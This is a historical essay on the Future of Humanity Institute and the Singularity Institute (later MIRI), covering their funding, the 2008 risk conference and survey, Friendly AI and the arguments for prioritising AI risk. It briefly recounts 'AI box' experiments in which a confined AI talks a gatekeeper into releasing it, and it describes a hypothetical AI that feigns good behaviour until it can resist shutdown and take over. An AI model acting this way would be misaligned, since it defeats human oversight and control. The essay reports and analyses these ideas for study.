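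This was an appeal for money, so it should be read with some caution. It is also hard to blame the funders for all the work on enhancement, because Bostrom had been writing about the subject since the 1990s and had put it into two of his four programmes before ENHANCE began. The evidence is limited, but it seems likely that the European grant increased the amount of work on a subject he had already chosen.

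The later insurance research is a clearer case. The insurer Amlin gave £900,000 for a 2013–2016 project on whether the whole industry's reliance on the same few catastrophe models was itself a danger. Sandberg calls the results useful but says the project "was not a natural fit", and the institute later handed the research to others.

By Sandberg's figures, the Martin School supplied about 60 per cent of the institute's funding up to 2016, and Amlin and private donors gave about 20 per cent each. He does not give a share for the European grant. The school did not ask for papers on enhancement, but it wanted research that could affect policy, and it helped pay for staff to take their findings to governments.

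### The book and conference of 2008

The institute's largest early effort on risk was *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the collection that Bostrom and Ćirković edited and Oxford University Press published in July 2008. It has 22 chapters. After the introduction come eight on background and method, including the long-term fate of the universe, biases in human judgement, what insurers know about catastrophes, and Richard Posner on public policy. The remaining thirteen take one danger each:

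- **Risks from nature:** supervolcanoes; comets and asteroids; exploding stars and other cosmic radiation.
- **Risks from unintended consequences:** climate change; pandemics; AI; physics experiments; social collapse.
- **Risks from hostile acts:** nuclear war; nuclear terrorism; biotechnology; nanotechnology; totalitarian government.

AI is therefore the subject of only one of the 22 chapters, or one of the thirteen on particular dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute wrote that chapter and the one on cognitive biases. He argued that AI might destroy humanity or, if it were Friendly, protect us from all the other risks. Some contributors concluded that their subject was not much of a threat. The chapter on climate change argues that it is unlikely to become a global catastrophe any time soon, and the one on physics experiments finds no credible danger.

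Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, gave the best short defence of covering these risks in one volume. He argued that separate research communities had traditionally studied each risk, but nobody can tell which is most pressing without comparing several. Studying them together also shows what they have in common. For example, several come from technologies with large benefits, so regulators face similar problems with each. Baum was glad that the editors had included AI and nanotechnology, which had little institutional support. But he found the chapters uneven, and he wanted a chapter on biodiversity loss and some discussion of formal methods for pooling expert opinion. He hoped for a sequel about what to do about the risks.

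Baum was sympathetic to the project and later ran a general-risk institute himself. His argument is right but incomplete, because a book with a different specialist for each danger puts the risks side by side but leaves much of the comparison to the reader. The space each risk gets is not a guide to its importance either. Bostrom's 2002 ranking had put badly programmed superintelligence well above asteroids, but the book gives them a chapter each.

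The book's launch was part of a conference at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. Most of the authors came. The Future of Humanity Institute listed 25 speakers, including a physicist from CERN, a NASA scientist, the president of the Society for Risk Analysis, and Joseph Cirincione, who ran the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works against nuclear proliferation. Others came from the much smaller groups: Yudkowsky; Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology; and James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

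The Future of Humanity Institute's provisional programme lists 21 titled talks. One was about AI, Yudkowsky's "(Artificial) Intelligence: The Wild Card", and he gave another about thinking rationally about the end of the world. Two talks were about nuclear weapons and two about comets and asteroids. The Oxford Martin School's notice of the event, *Conference*, includes ecological disasters that drastically reduce biodiversity among the topics, which filled one gap Baum had found in the book. The organisers also ran an informal survey of how likely people thought the various risks were. *New Scientist*, CNN and *The Scotsman* covered the conference, and Sandberg considers it an important step towards an academic community on the subject.

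The day after the conference, some of the participants met policymakers to discuss what governments, particularly Britain's, could do. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) gives the arguments in some detail. Bostrom said that most of the risks were man-made and proposed larger stockpiles of food and supplies, which would help after a nuclear war, a crop disease or anything else that disrupted trade. He also warned about secondary effects. A terrorist attack might kill a limited number of people, but the government's overreaction could kill at least ten times as many.

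The economist Robin Hanson, a research associate of the institute, compared social collapse to tripping on a staircase, where falling one step does little harm but can send a person down all the rest. Modern economies are specialised and depend on one another, so a failure in one can set off failures elsewhere, and people who no longer expect a long future stop honouring long-term arrangements such as mortgages. He wanted governments to make particular disasters less likely, strengthen society in general and plan for what to do once a collapse began.

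The workshop produced six recommendations for government, including more work against the spread of highly enriched uranium, an international process for assessing the risks of new biotechnology, planning for several catastrophes at once, and better forecasting methods, such as prediction markets. None of the six mentioned AI, so in 2008 the institute had definite proposals for ministers on uranium and food stores but nothing comparable on superintelligence.

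### The turn to AI

Sandberg says the staff had discussed existential risk from AI for years and that it was among the risks that worried them most, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research. Bostrom was also on the advisory board of the Singularity Institute. A small group that had to satisfy appointment panels and grant-givers had an obvious reason to publish on subjects with an existing literature, although Sandberg doesn't say that this was why AI research came later.

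In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general. While working on the chapter on AI, he found that the problem of machines more capable than people, especially machines that could improve themselves, was much deeper than he had expected. The chapter became a long research project and finally a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). A study group at the institute discussed the drafts, and some of those discussions led to separate papers.

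Other events pushed the institute in the same direction. By 2010 its work on cognitive enhancement was ending. Academics and the public were still very interested in the subject, but staff had concluded that it would probably matter less over the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. In January 2011 the institute held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first devoted explicitly to AI. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was very new, gave a talk, and participants passed around an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical research on AI safety.

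Ough links the change to the end, in the early 2010s, of an "AI winter", a period of little progress or funding. That may explain why the subject kept growing and why people outside Oxford began to listen. It is less convincing as the original cause, because Bostrom had started the book in 2009. According to Sandberg, the institute changed course mainly because its director thought harder about one item on a list of risks and concluded that it deserved most of his attention. By definition, a general-risk group is supposed to choose among risks in this way.

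The institute also kept working on more than one risk. The Amlin project on insurance began after the turn to AI, and staff later set up a team on biological risks. The Martin School's second round of funding, £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, paid for a programme on the impacts of future technology in general. Two of that programme's researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, produced the well-known estimate that 47 per cent of jobs might be at risk from automation, a subject unrelated to extinction. The institute had more freedom after *Superintelligence* made it famous. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and at its peak it had about 40 staff.

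### The closure in 2024

The university closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. The faculty had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

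The university has said much less in public. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute "after such consideration". The university also called the decision "difficult" and thanked the researchers in a statement included in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell whose headline quotes the critic Émile Torres. Neither statement gives a reason, but Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute.

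In January 2023, after learning that somebody else was about to release a racist email he had sent to the Extropy list in 1996, Bostrom published it himself with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted the apology as sincere. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had played no part in the closure. The affair cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years earlier, but it left the institute without its director at a bad time.

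Some of the criticism came from the institute's own people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that the institute did not invest enough in university politics. These admissions make it hard to attribute the institute's troubles to bureaucratic hostility alone. But the faculty's reasons for the freeze remain unknown, because its chair declined to speak to Ough and the university answered his detailed questions by repeating the statement it had already issued.

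The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on big questions in the same faculty, outlived Bostrom's institute. Ough describes its work as less zany and easier for other academics to recognise as academic. A former assistant director told him that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while Bostrom's institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". In 2008 a shortage of money had kept those two standards fairly close. Once donors were paying for the research that staff at Bostrom's institute most wanted to do, the staff had less need to write for the faculty's other philosophers, and the standards grew further apart.

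## An organisation for AI risk alone: the Singularity Institute

A single-risk group works on one source of catastrophe, as the B612 Foundation does with asteroids. The Singularity Institute worked on AI, and its *Strategic Plan* (2011) claimed that no other organisation was dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It was an unusual single-risk group because its founders had set out in 2000 to build what it later warned about, an AI more capable than people, and to do so quickly.

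### An institute for building AI

On 1 January 2000, nearly seven months before the founding, Yudkowsky posted a long plan, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), to several transhumanist mailing lists. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than ours, and proposed to get there by writing a "seed AI". This program would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again, and so on until it surpassed us. His target date was 2010, though he thought 2005 would be better. Volunteers would write the core as open-source software. Companies would then build an industry around it, at first selling AI tools that helped programmers find their mistakes. A non-profit body, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the first prototype and the final stage.

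The hurry came from Yudkowsky's belief that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a powerful enough AI could prevent this if it arrived first. The founders therefore had an existential risk in mind from the beginning, but it was the one Drexler had made famous, not AI. Bostrom's 2002 paper also favoured having superintelligence early, but counted it among the dangers. Yudkowsky had started out much more optimistic. In his 2008 essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled that in 1997 he had believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. On that view, delay had no benefits and only gave nanotechnology more time.

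Yudkowsky had also considered making people more intelligent. A reader commenting on his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted a December 2002 message in which he wrote that research on human enhancement would need at least a hundred million dollars a year and some way around the legal problems with American drug regulators. AI looked like something a small group could afford to attempt.

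### Dating the change of aim

According to MIRI, as the institute is now called, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with humane values would be a problem. His messages at the time fit these dates. In September 2000 he paused work on a paper about building a seed AI to write what he expected to be a small supplement on Friendly AI. When he announced a first version the following April, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), the supplement was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he wrote that he looked back at his 1997 proposals in late 2002 and saw how dangerous they were.

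The institute's stated aims changed more slowly. In April 2001 Yudkowsky announced on the Foresight Institute's website, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that the institute's long-term purpose was to design and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass humans. That July the institute began developing Flare, a programming language for AI, which it cancelled in 2003. As late as April 2004, the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) quoted the institute's website, which described a non-profit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". A month later Emerson (2004) called the institute a non-profit for "humane AI research" in *The SIAI Voice*, the bulletin he edited as executive director.

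These descriptions can be reconciled. Yudkowsky had become convinced that AI would be dangerous unless somebody designed it well, and he seems to have concluded that the people who understood the danger should design it.

*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, gives the official mission statements. "General AI", or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person.

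| Years | Official mission |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007 | Develop safe, stable and self-modifying general AI |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI; foster a research community; otherwise improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology |
| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, public awareness and advice; build such an AI "as necessary" |

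The 2007 change was smaller than it appears, because the institute still meant to develop the AI. Its mission did not mention human survival until 2010. So it is fair to say that Yudkowsky put the danger first by the end of 2002, but the institute took several more years to do so officially. Even in 2013 it kept the option of building its own AI.

### What "Friendly AI" meant

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses "Friendly" to describe AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and that act in ways that benefit people without harming them. The word describes behaviour, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like human feelings of friendship.

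Yudkowsky argued that designers could not rely on keeping the AI stupid or feeding it false beliefs, because a system that kept improving itself would eventually overcome both limitations. He also told them to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. He later explored this in his "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI shut off from the world and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. The gatekeeper let him out in each of the first three experiments, two in 2002 and one in August 2005, when Carl Shulman was the gatekeeper. Three games with the same person playing the AI are thin evidence about superintelligence, but they count against the confident claim that no gatekeeper would ever give in.

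If restraint fails, the AI must have the right goals, and people disagree about what those are. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over whether to drive on the right or the left. Both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there, so its programmers would not have to settle the dispute beforehand. He hoped that an ideal Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. But he invented the planet because he could not think of an interesting real issue that people argue about entirely in terms of a shared goal, which is a good reason to doubt how widely the method applies.

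He also answered a version of Bostrom's solar-system calculator in which the problem is the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved question in mathematics. Yudkowsky pointed out that everyone who hears this story, including the sceptic who tells it, immediately recognises the behaviour as unfriendly. We therefore already have the knowledge needed to make that judgement, and an AI that fully understood it might not need crude rules such as "never kill a human".

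This deals with only half of the worry, because a machine could understand exactly what people would object to and still have no goal that made it avoid those things. Most of the work therefore lies in designing the goals, which Yudkowsky covers in a chapter of nearly 150 pages.

He didn't want governments to hold AI back. In the list of policies at the end of the book, he marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) as negative and selective support as positive. Staff took a similar view some years later, arguing that a restrictive treaty would not be easy to enforce because countries and companies had so much to gain from AI. They also thought that a Friendly AI could help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear war, and that a ban would forgo those benefits.

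### Summits, fellows and OpenCog

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and from 2006 it put much of its effort into public events. It held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006 and repeated it every year until 2012, in the Bay Area or New York. Attendance had reached about a thousand by 2011. The speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil; Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook; and the scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Stephen Wolfram.

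In its strategic plan, the Singularity Institute said it held the Summit because the event spread its message, raised money and sometimes brought in researchers. The Summit was beginning to make a profit, and staff named David Chalmers, Steve Omohundro and James Miller as speakers who had gone on to do important work relevant to the institute's mission. But the talks also covered robotics, regenerative medicine and links between brains and computers, so high attendance was weak evidence that people cared about the danger from AI. In a February 2011 exchange with the institute, GiveWell said that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few explicitly endorsed the mission (Open Philanthropy, 2011).

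The institute started a summer intern programme in June 2008 and the Visiting Fellows Program in 2009. Fellows spent several weeks working with others on Friendly AI and rationality, and the institute used the programme to find future researchers. In October 2009 it launched The Uncertain Future, a website where people could build mathematical models of the effects of future technology.

**OpenCog**, a project to build general AI as open-source software, is harder to explain as work on risk. Its director was Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. He became the institute's director of research in September 2007, and in July 2008 the institute and a company, Novamente, backed OpenCog's founding. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, supported 11 interns that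 summer.

Yudkowsky had argued against developing general AI as open source seven years earlier, in a July 2001 mailing-list reply, *Re: question for the singularity institute people*. He said that open source works best when people already understand what they are building. Volunteers want running code that does something impressive, he argued, but a general AI might need an enormous amount of code before it did anything. He also thought the early work needed a very close-knit team. These are practical objections, but an open project also lets anyone take the code and ignore the safety work.

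Goertzel's work at the institute centred on OpenCog until 2010. Staff left the project out of the achievements and plans in their 2011 strategy, and MIRI leaves it out of its own history, in which the turn to safety is complete by 2003. Neither document gives a reason for the break, which probably had something to do with Yudkowsky's view that people like Goertzel were working on the wrong problem. He wrote on Less Wrong that general AI and Friendly AI were "not on the same planet or even in the same galaxy". The institute still kept ties to the wider field, and Yudkowsky published a paper on Friendly AI in the proceedings of the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence.

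### Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong

In November 2006 Robin Hanson, an economist and research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, started the blog Overcoming Bias. He and guest writers discussed how human judgement goes wrong and how to improve it. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays there on reasoning, decision theory (the study of how to choose well), morality and AI. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI on the blog, with guest posts by Shulman and Miller.

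Yudkowsky set up Less Wrong in February 2009 as a community blog, starting with his earlier essays. By August 2011 it had more than 100,000 visitors a month, and readers had formed local groups in London, New York, Paris and more than twenty other places.

The institute spent years teaching people to reason, partly to recruit. In April 2003, well before the blogs existed, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed bright programmers, and mentioned a planned book on rationality that would attract talent. Many of the visiting fellows first heard of the institute on Less Wrong. The teaching also brought in money. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction about clear thinking, and later surveys found that at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first come across the institute through it.

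The blogs also reached people who advised donors. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) was written by someone who knew about the subject only from the two blogs and a conversation with Michael Vassar, the institute's president. The writer was interested partly because so many people in the community thought critically about how to do the most good.

There was also an intellectual reason. Bostrom had argued that trial and error does not work against existential risks. If so, the designers of the first superintelligence have to work out the right goals beforehand. For this reason, the staff listed precision among the institute's values, and they described the most important problems as ones that only the exactly correct answer can solve.

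Yudkowsky also thought an intelligent person who read all of Less Wrong should be able to see why the existing general AI projects were misguided. This reason is less comfortable because he was a party to that dispute and treated agreement with him as a sign that his course in reasoning had worked.

The staff ran a "minicamp" and a "boot camp" on rationality in 2011, but that year they also planned to spin off the training so that the institute could concentrate on Friendly AI. The institute announced the new body, the Center for Applied Rationality, in its progress report for April 2012.

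### Amateurs or engineers

One Less Wrong reader, who claimed to have worked with the American military research agency DARPA, thought the institute's whole strategy was backwards. The reader argued that if AI was so dangerous, the institute ought to be the first to build a Friendly one, and should therefore recruit from Google, Intel, IBM and DARPA instead of from a mostly amateur pool. The reader added that Goertzel and others at least had designs and some working code, while the institute had only essays.

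Another reader replied that good engineers would come only if someone first convinced them the problem was worth their time, which meant setting out the arguments about risk. Yudkowsky answered that Google and the rest were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted a very small group of exceptionally able people, including winners of the mathematical and programming olympiads. There were no experts in Friendly AI to recruit, so he looked for talent and speed of learning. He also saw no point in starting to code before anyone knew what to write.

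There was a good case for choosing people who took the problem seriously, because a brilliant engineer who does not believe in the danger may bring it closer. This is a plausible complaint about OpenCog. But being worried about a problem does not qualify anyone to solve it. One reader, a doctoral student, doubted that skill at small contest problems carried over to research, and had met plenty of brilliant people at Google.

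The critic's request for results was better justified. Yudkowsky had been developing a new decision theory, and when the critic asked where the mathematics was, he replied that writing it up for publication mattered less than his book on rationality. He regarded academic publishing largely as a status game. Even some sympathetic readers disagreed, and one thought that a few high-quality technical papers would be better than the book at attracting the rare people he wanted. Without such papers, it was also very hard for outsiders to judge whether the group was making progress.

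The institute's own plan of August 2011 suggests that its staff had come to accept much of this. They made publishing research one of their top priorities, partly to gain credibility, and proposed to look for researchers at universities as well as olympiads. They also wrote that Yudkowsky would finish his books "and return to Friendly AI research", which implies that he had been away from it.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

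Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011 and moved the institute from outreach towards research. It sold the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, and on 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. From 2013 to 2018 its researchers worked mainly on mathematical foundations, such as how an AI should reason under uncertainty, including about mathematical claims it has not proved. The institute also held workshops, starting in November 2012, and paid for groups elsewhere to run their own.

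The leaders grew more worried in 2017, when they saw how quickly AI was attracting money and advancing, and they added a more engineering-heavy line of research. In 2018 they decided not to publish much of their research by default, in case it proved harmful, which made the work even harder for outsiders to judge. By 2020 they had concluded that neither their own research nor anyone else's was likely to solve the problem in time.

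After ChatGPT brought AI to public attention, MIRI shifted much of its effort in 2023 to warning a general audience, and in 2024 it started a programme on technical AI governance. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By November 2025 MIRI was saying on its website that its efforts had "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that human extinction was the default outcome. It called for a halt to all AI development until someone solves the alignment problem, roughly what Yudkowsky had called Friendly AI. In his plan of January 2000, by contrast, Yudkowsky had told supporters to be ready to fight or evade any regulation of AI, and to move the project to Australia or China if American law became too inconvenient.

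## Why some groups studied all catastrophic risks and others put AI first

The Singularity Institute put AI first from early in its history, while the Future of Humanity Institute began with large risks in general and turned to AI only after several years. People at the two institutes read the same papers and agreed about most of the dangers. They seem to have differed mainly in how far they trusted one chain of reasoning. Its fullest statement from the period is Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Yudkowsky (2006) had finished in draft two years earlier. Together with Bostrom's papers, the chapter supplies an argument with six premises:

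1. Natural risks are small, because humanity has survived them for so long.
2. New technologies carry most of the danger.
3. Among these, AI is likely enough to matter, and its effects would be total.
4. A good AI would reduce the other risks.
5. Almost nobody works on AI risk.
6. A small group can make a difference to it.

Anyone who accepts all six points has a strong reason to direct any additional funding to work on AI. Accepting only the points about nature and technology is a reason to worry less about asteroids, but not yet a reason to prioritise AI over engineered disease.

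### The record of survival

Our species is about 200,000 years old, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction in every century, our chance of lasting this long would have been about one in 500 million. At 0.1 per cent, it would have been roughly one in seven. The natural risk over the next hundred years is therefore probably well under 1 per cent, provided it has stayed about the same.

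According to Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, Bostrom opened the 2008 Oxford conference by pointing out that 99.9 per cent of all species are extinct. He also cited the Toba eruption of 73,000 years ago, which may have reduced our ancestors to fewer than 500 fertile women, though some researchers disagree. But one such near-extinction in 2,000 centuries would still imply a low risk in any single century.

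A deeper difficulty is that survivors would see a safe past however dangerous it had been. If half of 1,000 planets like ours suffered an enormous catastrophe, and nine in ten of those lost all intelligent life, 550 planets would still be inhabited, 500 that escaped and 50 that recovered. Only one inhabited planet in eleven would have a catastrophe in its history, although half of all the planets had suffered one. If the catastrophe were always fatal, nobody would find a trace of one. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, describes this bias.

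One reply is to look for evidence that does not depend on our having survived, such as craters on the Moon, which show how often large objects pass through our part of the solar system. This works well for asteroids but less well for supervolcanoes, whose traces are all on Earth.

Another reply, the later paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the reasoning itself and argues that the unobservable histories do not bias estimates from the historical record. This argument has some merit. Fewer planets would be inhabited in a more dangerous universe, so our existence may itself be evidence that the dangers were modest. Philosophers dispute whether people may treat their own existence as evidence in this way, but for the natural risk that astronomers understand best, the premise does not depend on the answer.

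### Danger from new technology

Humanity has survived for two hundred thousand years, but that doesn't show whether it would survive machines that nobody has built yet. Bostrom and Ćirković introduced their book and conference by saying that humanity's "unprecedented powers" bring new kinds of risk. Bostrom's 2002 ranking had nanotechnology and nuclear war at the top. New technology can also do unintended harm. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* lists accidents and faster environmental ruin alongside more devastating weapons.

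But technology protects people too. Telescopes find asteroids, vaccines stop epidemics, and a rich society can store more food than a poor one. If protection grew faster than danger, progress would make extinction less likely.

Yudkowsky answered that the means of attack usually come before the means of defence. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. These examples are all weapons, so they show little about technology as a whole, but they do support the narrower claim that a dangerous gap can open between a new weapon and the defence against it. The gap might only need to last a few years. This claim isn't specific to AI, and Phoenix and Treder could have made it just as well about molecular manufacturing.

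### How likely, and how total

In the Singularity Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote that they were not very confident that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades, but could not rule it out. They noted that researchers now had better algorithms, faster hardware, enormous data sets and more money from industry than earlier generations, and thought it best, given the stakes, to allow for the possibility.

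Sceptics could easily respond by pointing to AI's past failures. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College, where they expected ten men to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought such failures showed instead that AI is hard and, above all, that people very easily believe they understand it when they do not. That is fair, but it is also a reason to be cautious about any confident account of how a future AI will behave, including his own.

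To explain why the effects would be total, Yudkowsky first pointed out that human beings have no great claws or armour, yet their intelligence lets them dominate animals that do. People also tend to picture intelligence as ranging from a village idiot to Einstein, which Yudkowsky considered a small dot on the range from an amoeba to a human. An AI that kept redesigning itself need not stop at Einstein's level. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that the change might be sudden, because software seemed to be the bottleneck. By the time somebody wrote the right program, there could be more than enough computers to run many fast copies of it.

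Such a machine could harm people without hating them, because it might have other uses for the energy and materials they need to live. It might also behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, since being switched off would prevent it from reaching its goals. In the chapter, Yudkowsky sketched how an AI could use existing laboratories to get molecular nanotechnology, perhaps within about a week. He presented this as a guess, and a cleverer mind might find a better route, but his relies on a technology that many chemists thought impossible.

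Yudkowsky gave the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" to the mistake of inferring what an AI would do from what it could do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect one. Likewise, an AI's ability to wipe us out does not show that it will. The argument for extinction therefore needs a claim about an AI's goals as well as its power. Yudkowsky argued that human minds fill a tiny corner of an enormous space of possible minds, so he saw no reason to expect an AI's goals to include human welfare unless its designers deliberately chose such an AI.

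Robin Hanson disputed the other half of the argument, that a single AI could suddenly rise to power. In exchanges that MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he doubted that one project could improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. He expected many teams to contribute improvements that would spread through the economy, as earlier advances had. If so, AI could still transform the world, but no single machine would be in a position to take it over.

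In his chapter, Yudkowsky offered a partial reply, arguing that someone who prepares for a sudden jump in AI loses little if AI turns out to grow slowly, but someone who prepares only for slow growth may lose everything if the jump comes. This is a good reason for at least one group to prepare for the jump, but it does not make the jump more probable, and preparing for it can divert money from more likely dangers.

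### What a good AI would do about the other risks

Yudkowsky greatly preferred to face AI before nanotechnology. He thought a Friendly AI could help people to handle nanotechnology, but he could not see how nanotechnology would make it easier to build a Friendly AI. Nanotechnology would supply much more computing power, which would let less skilled people build an AI carelessly. He joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Bostrom had made a similar point in 2002 about the order in which technologies are developed.

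This is also an argument for hurrying, as Yudkowsky had concluded in 2000, but a team that hurries and fails brings the disaster forward. A future AI also can't protect anyone before it is built. If a nuclear war in 2015 would have ended civilisation, a diplomat who prevented it would have protected everyone, including the people who might later have built the AI.

By 2006 his answer to the worry about rushing was to speed up safety work in particular. He thought advancing a desirable technology was much easier than stopping a dangerous one, since stopping a technology tends to require everyone to agree. He still preferred AI to human enhancement, mainly because he did not expect enhancement to arrive in time. He wrote that he might change jobs if a method turned up that was easier and safer than AI, and powerful enough to matter.

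### Neglect

When Yudkowsky looked for technical work on making AI safe, he found mostly short, non-technical papers that did not refer to one another. The only major work they had in common was Isaac Asimov's fiction about the "Three Laws of Robotics". He acknowledged that Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, which had a section on risks, was an exception. Money was scarce as well. Even in the mid-2010s, after Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had only about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*.

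Yudkowsky suggested that AI researchers neglected Friendly AI because they had embarrassed themselves with large promises and developed a taboo against talking about human-level machines. Anyone who worked on Friendly AI seemed to be claiming a design powerful enough to need it. He admitted that this was speculation from personal conversations, and specialists do sometimes neglect a problem because they have looked at it and found nothing there. Still, his explanation is plausible, and it would also explain why so few experts had published a refutation. But molecular manufacturing was about as neglected as AI, so neglect is a reason to put AI ahead of nuclear war but hardly a reason to put it ahead of nanotechnology.

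### What a small group can do

Yudkowsky classified strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A "local" strategy needs only one determined team with enough money, a "majoritarian" one needs most of the relevant people, and a "unanimous" one fails if a single person defects. He thought raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, but far easier than achieving a global political change. If the first superintelligence determined what happened to everyone afterwards, one team that built it correctly would be enough.

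The same assumption makes the task frightening, because the team would have to succeed on its first try, before anyone less careful finished. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which the AI does not work as its designers intended, from philosophical failure, in which it works as intended but they intended the wrong thing.

By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues were making more modest claims. They wrote that the Singularity Institute was too small to do all the research itself but could "get the ball rolling". They favoured work whose benefits would compound, such as early theory and better forecasting.

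A small group can also push in the wrong direction. GreaterWrong's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book quotes an admission that people at MIRI introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major funder at a conference MIRI had organised. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that Yudkowsky played a critical part in the decision to start that company. Other people might have funded DeepMind or founded OpenAI anyway, so the size of the effect is unclear. These cases support the claim that a few people can affect the course of AI, but they are strong evidence against assuming that those people will know beforehand whether they are making it safer.

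### The case for breadth

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) recommended the "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, a percentage point gained by preventing a plague counts the same as one gained by making AI safer, so priorities depend on which risks are large and which ones people can reduce.

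In 2008 it was very uncertain which risks were most serious, and even Bostrom's 2002 ranking was only a rough impression. A group that commits itself to one danger may waste most of its effort if it has misjudged that danger, whereas a group that keeps comparing risks can change its focus, as the Oxford institute did when it turned to AI. But a handful of researchers split between a dozen subjects may not get far with any of them, which bears on whether one organisation should try to cover every risk.

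One danger can also make another more likely, and someone who studies AI alone will tend to miss these connections. Two hostile governments are more likely to race each other to build advanced AI, and Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that the winner of such a race might be the side most willing to give up safety for speed. If so, a diplomat who eases relations between the great powers also reduces the risk from AI, even without intending to. A pandemic could likewise weaken the institutions that a country would need to regulate a new technology.

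Some precautions protect against several kinds of catastrophe. Scattered refuges and stored food would help survivors rebuild after a nuclear war, a volcanic winter or a crop disease. They would probably do little against a hostile superintelligence, which could look for the survivors. People who think AI is by far the largest danger therefore have less reason to fund refuges and food stores, so the dispute again depends on how large each danger is.

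### The Oxford survey of 2008

The organisers of the July 2008 conference at Oxford tried to find out what the participants believed. They handed round an informal questionnaire that asked for a best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians, the middle answers for each question:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
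|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
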